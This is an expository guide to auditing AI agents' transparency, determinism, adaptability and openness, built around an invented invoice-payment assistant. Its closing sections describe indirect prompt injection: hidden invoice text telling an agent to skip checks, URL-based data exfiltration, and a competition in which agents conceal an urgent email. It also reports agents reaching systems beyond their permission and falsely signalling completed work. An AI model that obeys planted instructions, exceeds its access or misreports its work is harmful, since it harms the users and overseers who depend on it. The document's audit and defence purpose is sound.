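Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, asked 73 students to choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each of 150 missions. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was wrong 20% of the time. The basic display showed how much weight the program gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The fuller display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account, so students could notice when it had missed something.

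Students accepted 92% of the correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. They didn't reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations, and they became more inclined to agree with the program in general. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they again accepted more of the correct recommendations, with no significant change in how many wrong ones they rejected.

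The researchers then pooled these results with those of their earlier studies of the same task. On average, the fuller display increased correct acceptances, sped up decisions and lowered workload, but it did not increase correct rejections. That would be of limited use to the invented company, because its clerks already approve nearly everything and it needs them to catch more of the wrong payments.

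Letting students decide when to see the fuller display didn't make them more accurate either. They asked for it on about 41% of missions, more often when a mission looked difficult.

Recommendations may discourage people from checking. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students a similar task, with recommendations in only half of it. Students were better at telling whether the program's information was accurate when the program made no recommendation, but they chose the right vehicle more often and decided faster when it made one. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation, so hiding the assistant's proposal from the clerk could worsen the clerk's decisions.

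Johnson and colleagues list the machine's reasoning and its confidence among the things an approver needs. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, supports only the need for reasoning. Showing people more of the program's reasoning made them more accurate and reduced their workload, but showing them how confident the program was did not improve their accuracy.

Results from other tasks are less consistent. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall trend towards a benefit from transparency. Only two found a higher workload. In one, people spent longer looking at the displays, and in the other they had more text to read. Twelve of the 17 used people with no expertise in the job, typically students or local residents.

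The review also covers experiments with licensed nuclear operators. When displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, operators responded faster to faults and reported a lower workload. In another experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant while separate displays showed its activities. These displays brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations and did less checking. Supervising an AI agent is closer to the setup in this second experiment.

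Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. The pooled result from the vehicle task is compatible with this, because it came from one research group that used much the same displays each time. The benefit probably depends on what the extra information is and where people see it.

The low workload in most of these experiments may also not hold in every job. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, cite earlier findings that extra detail takes time to process and can distract people from what is critical. Their program estimates a person's trust from how often they follow its recommendations and their workload from how quickly they respond, then adjusts how much information it shows. They report that this can improve the joint performance of person and machine, whereas Tatasciore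 and colleagues found no gain from letting the person choose how much information to see.

A company that adds the assistant's reasons to the approval screen can repeat the planted-error test to see whether the reasons help clerks catch errors. If clerks approve payments faster but still catch only 40% of the errors, the new screen has saved time without stopping any more wrong payments.

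## Assessing determinism

Simmler and Frischknecht assess determinism by asking whether input A always leads to the same output B. It does if each state of the system fixes the next, and such a system is determined.

The paper also uses the stricter term "deterministic" for a system that is both determined and transparent, meaning that people can see every step between input and output. A program that weighs several factors in a fixed way that nobody can trace is determined but not deterministic. Most engineers use "deterministic" to mean only that the output is repeatable, so a vendor who calls a product deterministic is probably not promising that a clerk can trace how it produced a result.

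Simmler and Frischknecht write that a system can be indetermined, for example, because its programmers built in a chance factor to vary the output, or because they linked it to an outside variable whose value they don't yet know. The second example is debatable. A payment program that converts dollars at the day's exchange rate can pay different amounts for the same invoice on Monday and Tuesday. But if the exchange rate counts as part of the input, the program is determined, since the same invoice at the same rate always gives the same payment. An assessor therefore has to decide what counts as input before judging whether the same input always gives the same output.

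### What counts as the same input

The invented assistant works from much more than the invoice. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, describes an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored memory, the available tools and the surrounding environment, including files, databases and the clock. If any of these changes between two runs, the second run isn't a repeat of the first.

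| What to hold fixed | How a change could alter the assistant's decision | How an auditor can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and instructions | Someone adds a line telling the assistant to prefer recent orders | Save the full text sent to the model and reuse it |
| Stored memory | The assistant has noted a clerk's correction to this supplier's last invoice | Restore the same copy of the memory before every run |
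| Model version | The vendor replaces the model but keeps the product name | Request a dated version and record it |
| Date and time | An early-payment discount expires at midnight | Set the clock on the test copy |
| Outside data | A colleague closes the purchase order between runs | Replay recorded results for every lookup |

Holding memory and outside data fixed also keeps the four dimensions separate. A decision that changes because the assistant learned from a correction belongs under adaptability, and outside data that changes between runs belongs under openness.

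### Repeatable, predictable and correct

Determinism is a property of the system, while predictability also depends on what a person knows about it. A program with 4,000 matching rules might always treat the same invoice the same way and still surprise a clerk who has never seen that kind of invoice. Conversely, a program that picks 5% of payments at random for a manual check is not deterministic, but the clerk can predict that it will pick about 500 of the month's 10,000 payments.

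A determined system can also be wrong every time. If the assistant is determined and reads "1.250" on a German invoice as €1.25 instead of €1,250, it will underpay that invoice on every run. An auditor can at least reproduce such a mistake, which makes it easier to fix than one that appears once in 50 runs.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and changing bookings. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, failed all 20 attempts at 504 of the tasks. Its results were highly predictable, but it would be unsuitable for handling refunds.

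### How a language model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next step.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a simplified example in which a customer-support agent chooses among four tokens, each standing for an action. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a person, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of token *i* is

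p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) ÷ the sum of e^(z(j)/T) over all tokens *j*,

where z is the score and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest score, and a high one spreads it out.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Pass to a person | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
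| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects the lookup, and one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects handing the case to a person. More than a third of runs would therefore begin with something other than the lookup. Since the chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next step, one different draw can lead to different tool calls and a different outcome for the customer.

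The numbers only look random. A formula generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. If the company could fix the seed and everything else, sampling would no longer make the assistant's output vary.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling. The formula would then divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. However, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't let users set the temperature.

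Setting the temperature to 0 can also make an agent worse. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built on three open models 60,000 times on a set of 500 software problems. With one version of the agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0. Scores also varied from run to run at least as much at temperature 0 as at the higher settings, even though the agents were no longer sampling.

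### Variation at temperature 0

Part of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each score, so changing the order can shift the scores slightly.

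Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that graphics processors (GPUs) do not fully explain the changing order, although many engineers had blamed them because their parallel cores may finish in a different sequence each time. The company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

The company traced most of the variation to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The score a model gives a token can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't see or control the other requests, so the service is nondeterministic to that user.

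Most of these shifts have no effect, because the same token still has the highest score. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny shift can swap their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the shifts also matter when sampling is on, because they change the probabilities.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

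The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the standard software answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42.

Other developers have since built on this method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models, and *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a different method with the same goal. Besides batch size, the type and number of GPUs and the precision of the arithmetic also changed models' answers at temperature 0 in work by Yuan and colleagues, cited in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). A company that rents a model over the internet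 usually controls none of these factors, so it has to ask what the vendor guarantees.

The problem may be smaller for a payment system than the Feynman answers suggest. Both versions of the birthplace were correct, since Queens is part of New York City, and 80 different texts might all agree on the facts. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that variation at temperature 0 also affects the final answer that software extracts from the text, which for the invented assistant is the payment.

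### The repeated-run test

An auditor can test determinism by running the same inputs many times and comparing the decisions. For the invented assistant, the decision consists of the matched order, the supplier's account, the amount, and whether to pay or hold the invoice. Two runs that reach the same decision count as the same, even if they explain it in different words.

The auditor should read the decision from the payment record, because the assistant's closing message may not match the record. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had made a tool call meant to change the records and ended the conversation as though the work were complete.

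The test copy should use the same temperature and model version as the live system, and the auditor has to reset the copy's memory after each run so that one run can't influence the next. Fifty runs on a quiet server at 3 a.m. might agree only because the batch size never changed, so the auditor should also spread the runs over several days and times of day.

Suppose the auditor draws 20 invoices at random and runs each 50 times. The payment decision never changes for 17 of them and varies for 3:

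| Invoice | Most common decision | Other decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | March order, 49 runs | April order, 1 run |
| B | Pay, 44 runs | Hold for a clerk, 6 runs |
| C | Full payment, 30 runs | Part payment, 20 runs |

If the auditor really held the input fixed, a single difference in output is enough to answer Simmler and Frischknecht's question with a no, making the assistant indetermined. Three of the 20 invoices showed a difference, which suggests a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%.

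No number of identical runs can prove that a system is determined, but they put an upper bound on how often it varies. If the assistant departs from its usual decision on an invoice with probability p, the chance of seeing no departure in 50 independent runs is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is about 6%. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs, gives nearly the same bound (3 ÷ 50 = 6%). For each of the 17 steady invoices, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the decision changes in no more than about 6% of runs. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 runs without a difference.

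Combining the 17 invoices into 850 runs and reporting a bound of 0.4% would be misleading, because the auditor picked those invoices after seeing that they didn't vary. Averaging across many easy invoices would also hide one with two nearly tied orders.

The company could use the variation as a warning by running every live invoice three times and sending it to a clerk whenever the results differ. The results would differ about 72% of the time on invoice C but only about 6% of the time on invoice A, where the assistant also rarely departs from its usual decision. The check would never catch the misread German invoice, because all three runs would produce the same wrong amount.

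### Consistency across repeated attempts

Researchers who test AI agents usually measure whether repeated attempts succeed, not whether they match. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k do. The two can differ widely. In one setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of problems on a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times.

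An agent can have a high average success rate and a very low pass^k. If it had an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 12% of tasks. If it always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth, its average and its pass^20 would both be 90%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes and never solves, which distinguishes these two kinds of agent.

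Li and colleagues report enough detail to do this for current models on their 507 business tasks:

| Model | Average success | Succeeded in all 20 attempts | Mixed results | Failed all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks (48%) | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (46%) | 129 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25%) | 334 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 (20%) | 347 | 58 |
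| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 (16%) | 358 | 67 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13%) | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 succeeded every time on nearly twice as many tasks. Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but its results were mixed on only a quarter of the tasks, compared with two-thirds for GPT-5.4. These counts are safer to compare than the paper's pass^20 percentages, because the percentages for most models include partial credit for a task solved 19 times out of 20, while the one for Opus 5 appears not to.

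The table doesn't measure determinism in the strict sense. Li and colleagues left sampling on, and another language model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time, so the inputs weren't identical. Some of the mixed results may come from the customer. Looking only at success and failure also misses some variation, because an agent can fail 20 times, each in a different way.

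Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of tests. They kept the tasks fixed and set the temperature to 0 where they could. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their approach varies more from run to run. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

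Results for Opus 5 and Astra, which came out too late for that study, suggest that the newest models can be much steadier. But newer models aren't always steadier. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time on fewer tasks than the older GPT-5.4 did.

Steadiness is also a poor guide to the tasks that an agent gets wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks. In one group, Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents didn't solve any task on all three attempts, and the best agent solved 11% of the tasks on all three.

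## Assessing adaptability

To assess adaptability, Simmler and Frischknecht ask, "Is the system able to learn from its experience?" Suppose that in May an invoice assistant matches an invoice to the March order, and in June it matches the same invoice to the April order. It may have learned something in between, or its output may have varied at random.

The example of a system "drawing upon a machine learning algorithm" is too broad. Developers use machine learning to create every language model, but usually stop training it before release. A company may therefore use exactly the same model in December as in January. An assessor should go by the question, which concerns what the system learns in use.

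### Four ways a system can change

| What changes | Example in the invented company | Is it the system's own learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), during use | Software retrains the model every night on the clerk's corrections | Yes |
| A memory that the system consults later | The assistant notes that a supplier quotes delivery numbers instead of order numbers | Yes |
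| Behaviour within one conversation | After a correction to the third invoice in a batch, the assistant treats the rest differently | Disputed |
| The version, when the supplier installs an update | The vendor replaces the language model | No |

Memory counts toward adaptability even though the model stays the same, because the scale describes the whole system. The assistant has learned from experience if it writes the memory itself, for example by recording a lesson from a correction. A clerk who types the same sentence into the assistant's instructions has reprogrammed it.

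Researchers call the third kind in-context learning. One argument for counting it as learning is that the assistant does better after a correction without anyone reprogramming it, which is what most people mean by the word. But the correction is only part of the model's input, and its effect disappears when the conversation ends. Simmler and Frischknecht write that a learning system's output can be "permanently adapted", which favours the stricter view. Some agents, however, work in a single session for days, and a correction that lasts that long has much the same effect as a stored note. An assessor can account for this by recording how long a session lasts and whether a correction to one invoice affects later invoices.

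A supplier's update doesn't count even if the supplier trained the new version on the company's own invoices, because people chose the data, tested the result and decided to install it. If the supplier's software did all of this every night with nobody checking, the update would belong in the first row.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Human-factors researchers use similar words for changes in how a person and a machine divide the work. In adaptable automation the person changes the division, and in adaptive automation the machine does.

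Suppose an assistant may pay invoices under €200 without asking a clerk. If the clerk raises the limit to €500, the automation is adaptable. If the assistant raises the limit itself whenever more than 300 invoices are waiting, the automation is adaptive. Either way, the level of automation rises for payments between €200 and €500. The assistant need not have learned anything, because a fixed rule is enough to change the limit. It could also learn from every correction while the clerk continued to approve every payment.

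Simmler and Frischknecht call a system that learns "adaptable", which makes the terms easy to confuse. A buyer who sees "adaptable" or "adaptive" in a brochure should ask whether the product changes how it does its work or how much of the work it does.

### The fixed-set test

An auditor can test whether a system has learned by giving it the same cases before and after a period of use. Before the hypothetical assistant goes live, the auditor picks 100 invoices at random and saves them, everything the assistant would look up, and a copy of its memory. The auditor runs each invoice several times and records the most common decision.

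After a month, the auditor runs the 100 invoices again with the assistant's current memory, then once more with the memory reset to the saved copy. The auditor keeps the model version and outside data fixed, as in the repeated-run test, and prevents the test copy from writing to its memory.

Suppose 7 of the 100 decisions differ from the originals with memory on, and 1 differs with memory reset. Memory can't explain the change after the reset, so some of the seven changes may also be random. If the invoice that changed after the reset is among the seven, six decisions changed only with memory on. If memory made no difference, each of those six would have been just as likely to change only with memory reset, and the chance of all six changing only with memory on would be 1 in 64.

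This is fairly strong evidence of learning, but it doesn't prove that memory caused each change. The auditor can check by running each of the seven invoices 20 more times with memory on and 20 with it reset. If the new decision appears in all 20 runs with memory and in none without, memory is almost certainly the cause. If an invoice's decision changes about equally often in both sets, the decision is merely unstable.

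If the same 8 decisions had differed both with memory on and with it reset, the cause would be something the reset didn't undo. The supplier might have replaced the model, or the model might have updated its own parameters. To test for either, the auditor would have to restore the old model as well. A company that rents its model may be unable to do this, and would then have to ask the supplier what changed.

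A random set can also miss learning that affects only a few suppliers. If clerks corrected invoices from suppliers that send 2% of the total, a set of 100 would contain only about two of their invoices. The auditor should add more invoices from those suppliers and report the results separately. Even if no decisions changed in the random set, by the rule of three, up to about 3% of all decisions could have changed, or 300 invoices a month.

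Learning doesn't always make a system better. Suppose four of the six changed decisions are now right and two are now wrong. Perhaps a clerk once moved a payment to a newer order because the supplier had cancelled the old one, and the assistant now picks the newer order every time. The assistant can also learn errors from approvals. In the planted-error example, clerks approve about 60 wrong payments a month, and an assistant that took each approval as confirmation would learn to repeat those errors.

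### What learning does to earlier approvals

A system that learns after testing is no longer the same system that people tested. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) raises this concern about medical software, where an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version regulators reviewed.

In the invented company, six changes in 100 would mean the assistant decides about 600 of its 10,000 monthly invoices differently from the version the company approved, with a 95% confidence interval of about 280 to 1,250. Earlier results for transparency and determinism may also be out of date. A developer who could trace nearly every match in May might be unable to do so in June without seeing the assistant's new notes.

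The company could turn learning off, but clerks would then have to make the same corrections every month. It could instead leave learning on and decide in advance which changes to accept, and regulators face the same choice.

### The EU definition of an AI system

Under the EU AI Act's definition, an AI system operates with varying levels of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour during use. The system may then give different results for the same inputs, and the fixed-set test checks for such differences.

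According to the guidelines, the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so the invented company's assistant would still meet the definition if the company turned off its memory. But a system must be able to infer, so a program that only follows rules written by people, such as one that looks for an order number in a fixed place, falls outside the definition.

However, the European Commission adds that some systems with a narrow capacity to infer may fall outside the definition because they have little ability to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This comes close to making adaptiveness a condition again, although a system can adjust its output without learning. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

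The Act also treats autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties, whereas Simmler and Frischknecht count adaptability as part of autonomy. The Act uses "autonomy" to mean some independence from human involvement, which is closer to what they call automation.

The definition only helps to decide whether the Act applies. A separate rule covers changes to systems that need a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the initial assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that documentation must be. The paper points to the US system for medical devices as the most developed model.

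### Agreeing changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. The maker can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; reissued August 2025) explains what to include in a plan.

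A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will change in the same way.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
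- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and together, and explains how it will reduce the risks.

Changes must stay within the device's intended use. A maker that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seek its seizure.

Only some of these changes involve a system's own learning. The FDA distinguishes changes that software makes automatically, which it also calls continuous learning, from those that need human action or review. It will consider plans for automatic changes, but warns that they are more complex and suggests setting boundaries on them. Devices may also adapt to individual hospitals or patients, so two copies of the same product could come to behave differently.

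One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In one scenario, the retrained model meets both requirements, so the maker can release it. In another, the model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan didn't cover it or include a way to test it.

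The example compares each new version with the original device, not the previous version, so that small losses don't add up. If each update only had to come within 2 percentage points of the one before, performance could fall by 20 points over ten updates.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a real update to Fibresolve under such a plan. The program helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only a chest scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the old model when this information is missing.

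The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, and the results agreed for 290 of them. Version 1 detected the disease in 34 of the 83 patients who had it, and version 2 detected it in 37. Of the 217 patients without the disease, version 1 correctly cleared 188 and version 2 cleared 191. Eight of the ten changed results therefore went from wrong to right, and two went from right to wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the study doesn't show that version 2 is better.

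Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the statistical targets set for the original device and show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. It passed the comparison with version 1, detected 45% of the patients with the disease, and correctly cleared 88% of those without it, above the study's thresholds of 30% and 80%. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. The study is weak evidence about systems that learn by themselves, because people developed and tested this update before release.

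Regulators elsewhere are moving towards the same approach. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of medical-device regulators, recommends the same three parts and keeping changes within the original intended use. It also recommends that makers not release a change that fails its tests. The document creates no legal requirements, and some countries may not accept such plans.

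The invented company could write a similar plan for its assistant. The plan might let the assistant learn which reference number each supplier uses, but not new bank details. Every month, the auditor would rerun the fixed set and compare the decisions with the original ones. If the plan allowed no more than one new mistake per 100 invoices, the assistant would fail after its first month, because two matches that had been right were now wrong. Restoring the old memory would remove the two mistakes, but also the four improvements. Since the memory consists of written notes, the company could try deleting only the notes responsible and repeat the test. It could not fix the mistakes as easily if the assistant had learned by changing its parameters.

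## Assessing openness

Simmler and Frischknecht assess openness by asking whether a system can expand its original input by cooperating with other systems or by gathering data flexibly. Either ability is enough for a yes, so a single answer covers both.

A system can have unrestricted information sources without unrestricted partner programs, or the reverse. A research program might search the whole web but never exchange messages with another program. A scheduling assistant might agree delivery dates with whatever software a supplier uses but accept only a date from it. An assessor should record an answer for each property, and a later scheme splits openness in two.

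A system can receive new input and still be closed. A pocket calculator receives numbers that nobody listed in advance, but its makers designed it to accept only numbers. Simmler and Frischknecht put simple calculators at the bottom of their scale. A program that looks for an order number in a fixed place on the page is closed in the same way. The hypothetical invoice assistant is different because it reads whatever text a sender puts in an invoice.

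### Why openness ranks highest

Openness separates level 5 of technical autonomy from level 4. A learning system at level 4 is limited to its own experience, while an open one also takes in data that no operator or programmer fully controls. Nobody can predict what data it will receive or whom it will interact with, so its actions are harder to foresee and trace. Simmler and Frischknecht give the example of a learning program connected to an internet database that keeps supplying new data.

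Cooperation adds to the uncertainty because agents can delegate tasks to one another and solve problems together that none could solve alone. The solution arises from their coordination, so no programmer defines it in advance.

This reasoning doesn't apply equally to every kind of cooperation. If a company pairs its assistant with one program that checks for duplicate invoices, everyone knows which program the assistant will deal with. The question's wording still counts this as cooperation, but the reason for ranking openness highest hardly applies. The reason is also weaker when a program handles outside data by simple rules. A program that copies the lowest price from any shop's web page has unpredictable input, but anyone can say what it will do with that input.

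### Reading and acting

Openness concerns only what a system takes in, but much of the risk lies in what it can change outside itself. Suppose one program searches the entire web and shows a clerk a summary, while another reads a single internal folder and can send money. Only the web program is open, but its mistakes mislead a clerk who can still check the summary, whereas the other program's mistakes cost money. Giving the web program the ability to send money would make it far more dangerous, but it would be no more open than before.

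The automation scale shows whether the machine needs someone's consent to act, but not whether the action is a calendar entry or a bank transfer. An assessor should therefore record what the system can read separately from what it can change.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents. It lists each agent's sources of information as its "observation space" and the tools it can use to change things as its "action space". For Claude Code, both lists consist of files, commands, and connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI systems to outside data and tools.

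A channel for reading can also carry information out. When the invented assistant looks up a supplier in a public register, whoever runs the register learns the supplier's name. The address in a web page request can contain almost any text. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 security researchers found attacks of this general kind on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, that used web addresses to extract data from services connected to the browser.

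### The channel inventory

An assessor can assess openness by listing every channel through which the system receives information or changes something. The assessor then marks each channel as reading or acting, and as restricted or unrestricted. A reading channel is restricted if the company can say in advance who can put content there. An acting channel is restricted if the company has fixed in advance what the system can change, and for whom.

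The invented assistant has four channels:

| Channel | Reading or acting | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail attachments | Reading | No. Anyone who knows the address can send one |
| Purchase orders | Reading | Yes. Only the company's buyers can write them |
| Public company register | Reading, though each search sends out a supplier's name | No. The web address is fixed, but any company can file an entry |
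| Payment queue | Acting | No. The queue accepts any account number and any amount |

A source can be fixed without being restricted. The company chose the register, for example, but strangers supply much of its text. The register is still safer than the attachments if its staff check what companies file.

The assistant is open because of its sources. It doesn't cooperate with other agents, although some of its invoices may come from a supplier's AI agent without anyone at the company knowing. If the company let the assistant reply to e-mails, it could negotiate with such an agent, which would count as cooperation.

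The assessor should look for systems that combine an unrestricted reading channel with an unrestricted acting one, because a stranger may be able to influence what such a system does. The invented company has this combination, and could remove it by making the queue accept only bank accounts from a list its staff maintain. The assistant would be just as open as before, but a stranger's invoice could no longer introduce a new account. The assistant could still pay the wrong supplier on the list or pay the right one twice.

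Some inventory entries cover many channels. A web browser can reach millions of sites, and a command line can do nearly anything the user's account allows. An MCP connection gives access to whatever tools its server offers. The assessor should list each of those tools separately and redo the list when someone adds one.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems they were not meant to, so a company must compare what an agent actually accesses with what it is permitted to access. The tool log records which tools the agent called and the details it passed to them, while the network log records which outside addresses its computer contacted. The network log should come from the company's firewall or another device that the agent can't alter.

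Suppose the invented company's network log for one month shows requests to 340 web addresses that aren't in the inventory. The auditor finds that the software that opens attachments also loads any images linked in them. Nobody had thought of this as a channel, but it lets anyone who sends an attachment make the company's computer contact a website they choose. The company can switch the feature off or add it to the inventory as an unrestricted channel.

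Logs show only the channels that the system used during the period they cover. To test a restriction, the auditor can create a test invoice with a link to a harmless page that the company controls and check whether the page receives a request. The company can probably close any channel in the inventory that the assistant hasn't used all year.

### Instructions hidden in outside data

An AI agent decides what to do by reading text, which includes its standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it retrieves from outside. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that the agent has no structural mechanism for separating these sources. An attacker who can't instruct the agent directly can therefore plant an instruction in something it will read, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. If the agent follows the instruction, it may use its tools for the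 attacker instead of the user.

In the invented company, a sender could put white text on the white background of an invoice. The clerk wouldn't see it, but the assistant would read it. The hidden text might contain an instruction for the assistant to skip a check, whereas the false account number in ordinary invoice fraud might fool a person as easily as a machine.

Developers can mark outside text as untrusted or tell the model to ignore any instructions in it. According to *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, these measures make attacks harder but don't fix the underlying weakness, since the planted text still reaches the model in the same form as everything else. Restricting the payment queue, by contrast, works even when the model follows the planted instructions.

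*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition that measured how often such attacks succeed. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent e-mails. An attacker who controls part of a marketing e-mail tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

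An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all.

Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent and succeeded at the average rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that receives 10,000 invoices a month might not notice 140 more.

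These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies might do better. Attacks that the user would notice mostly didn't count. The models date from 2025, and most ran with reasoning mode off.

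Newer tests give a wide range of results, partly because they use different agents and attacks. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports that attacks fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs of one company's agent software. *INFUSE* (2026), which covers several families of models, some of them old, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcome and 15.4% when simpler checks do. It also found that planted text can interfere with the user's task. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, completed 77.5% of its tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one, as judged by a language model.

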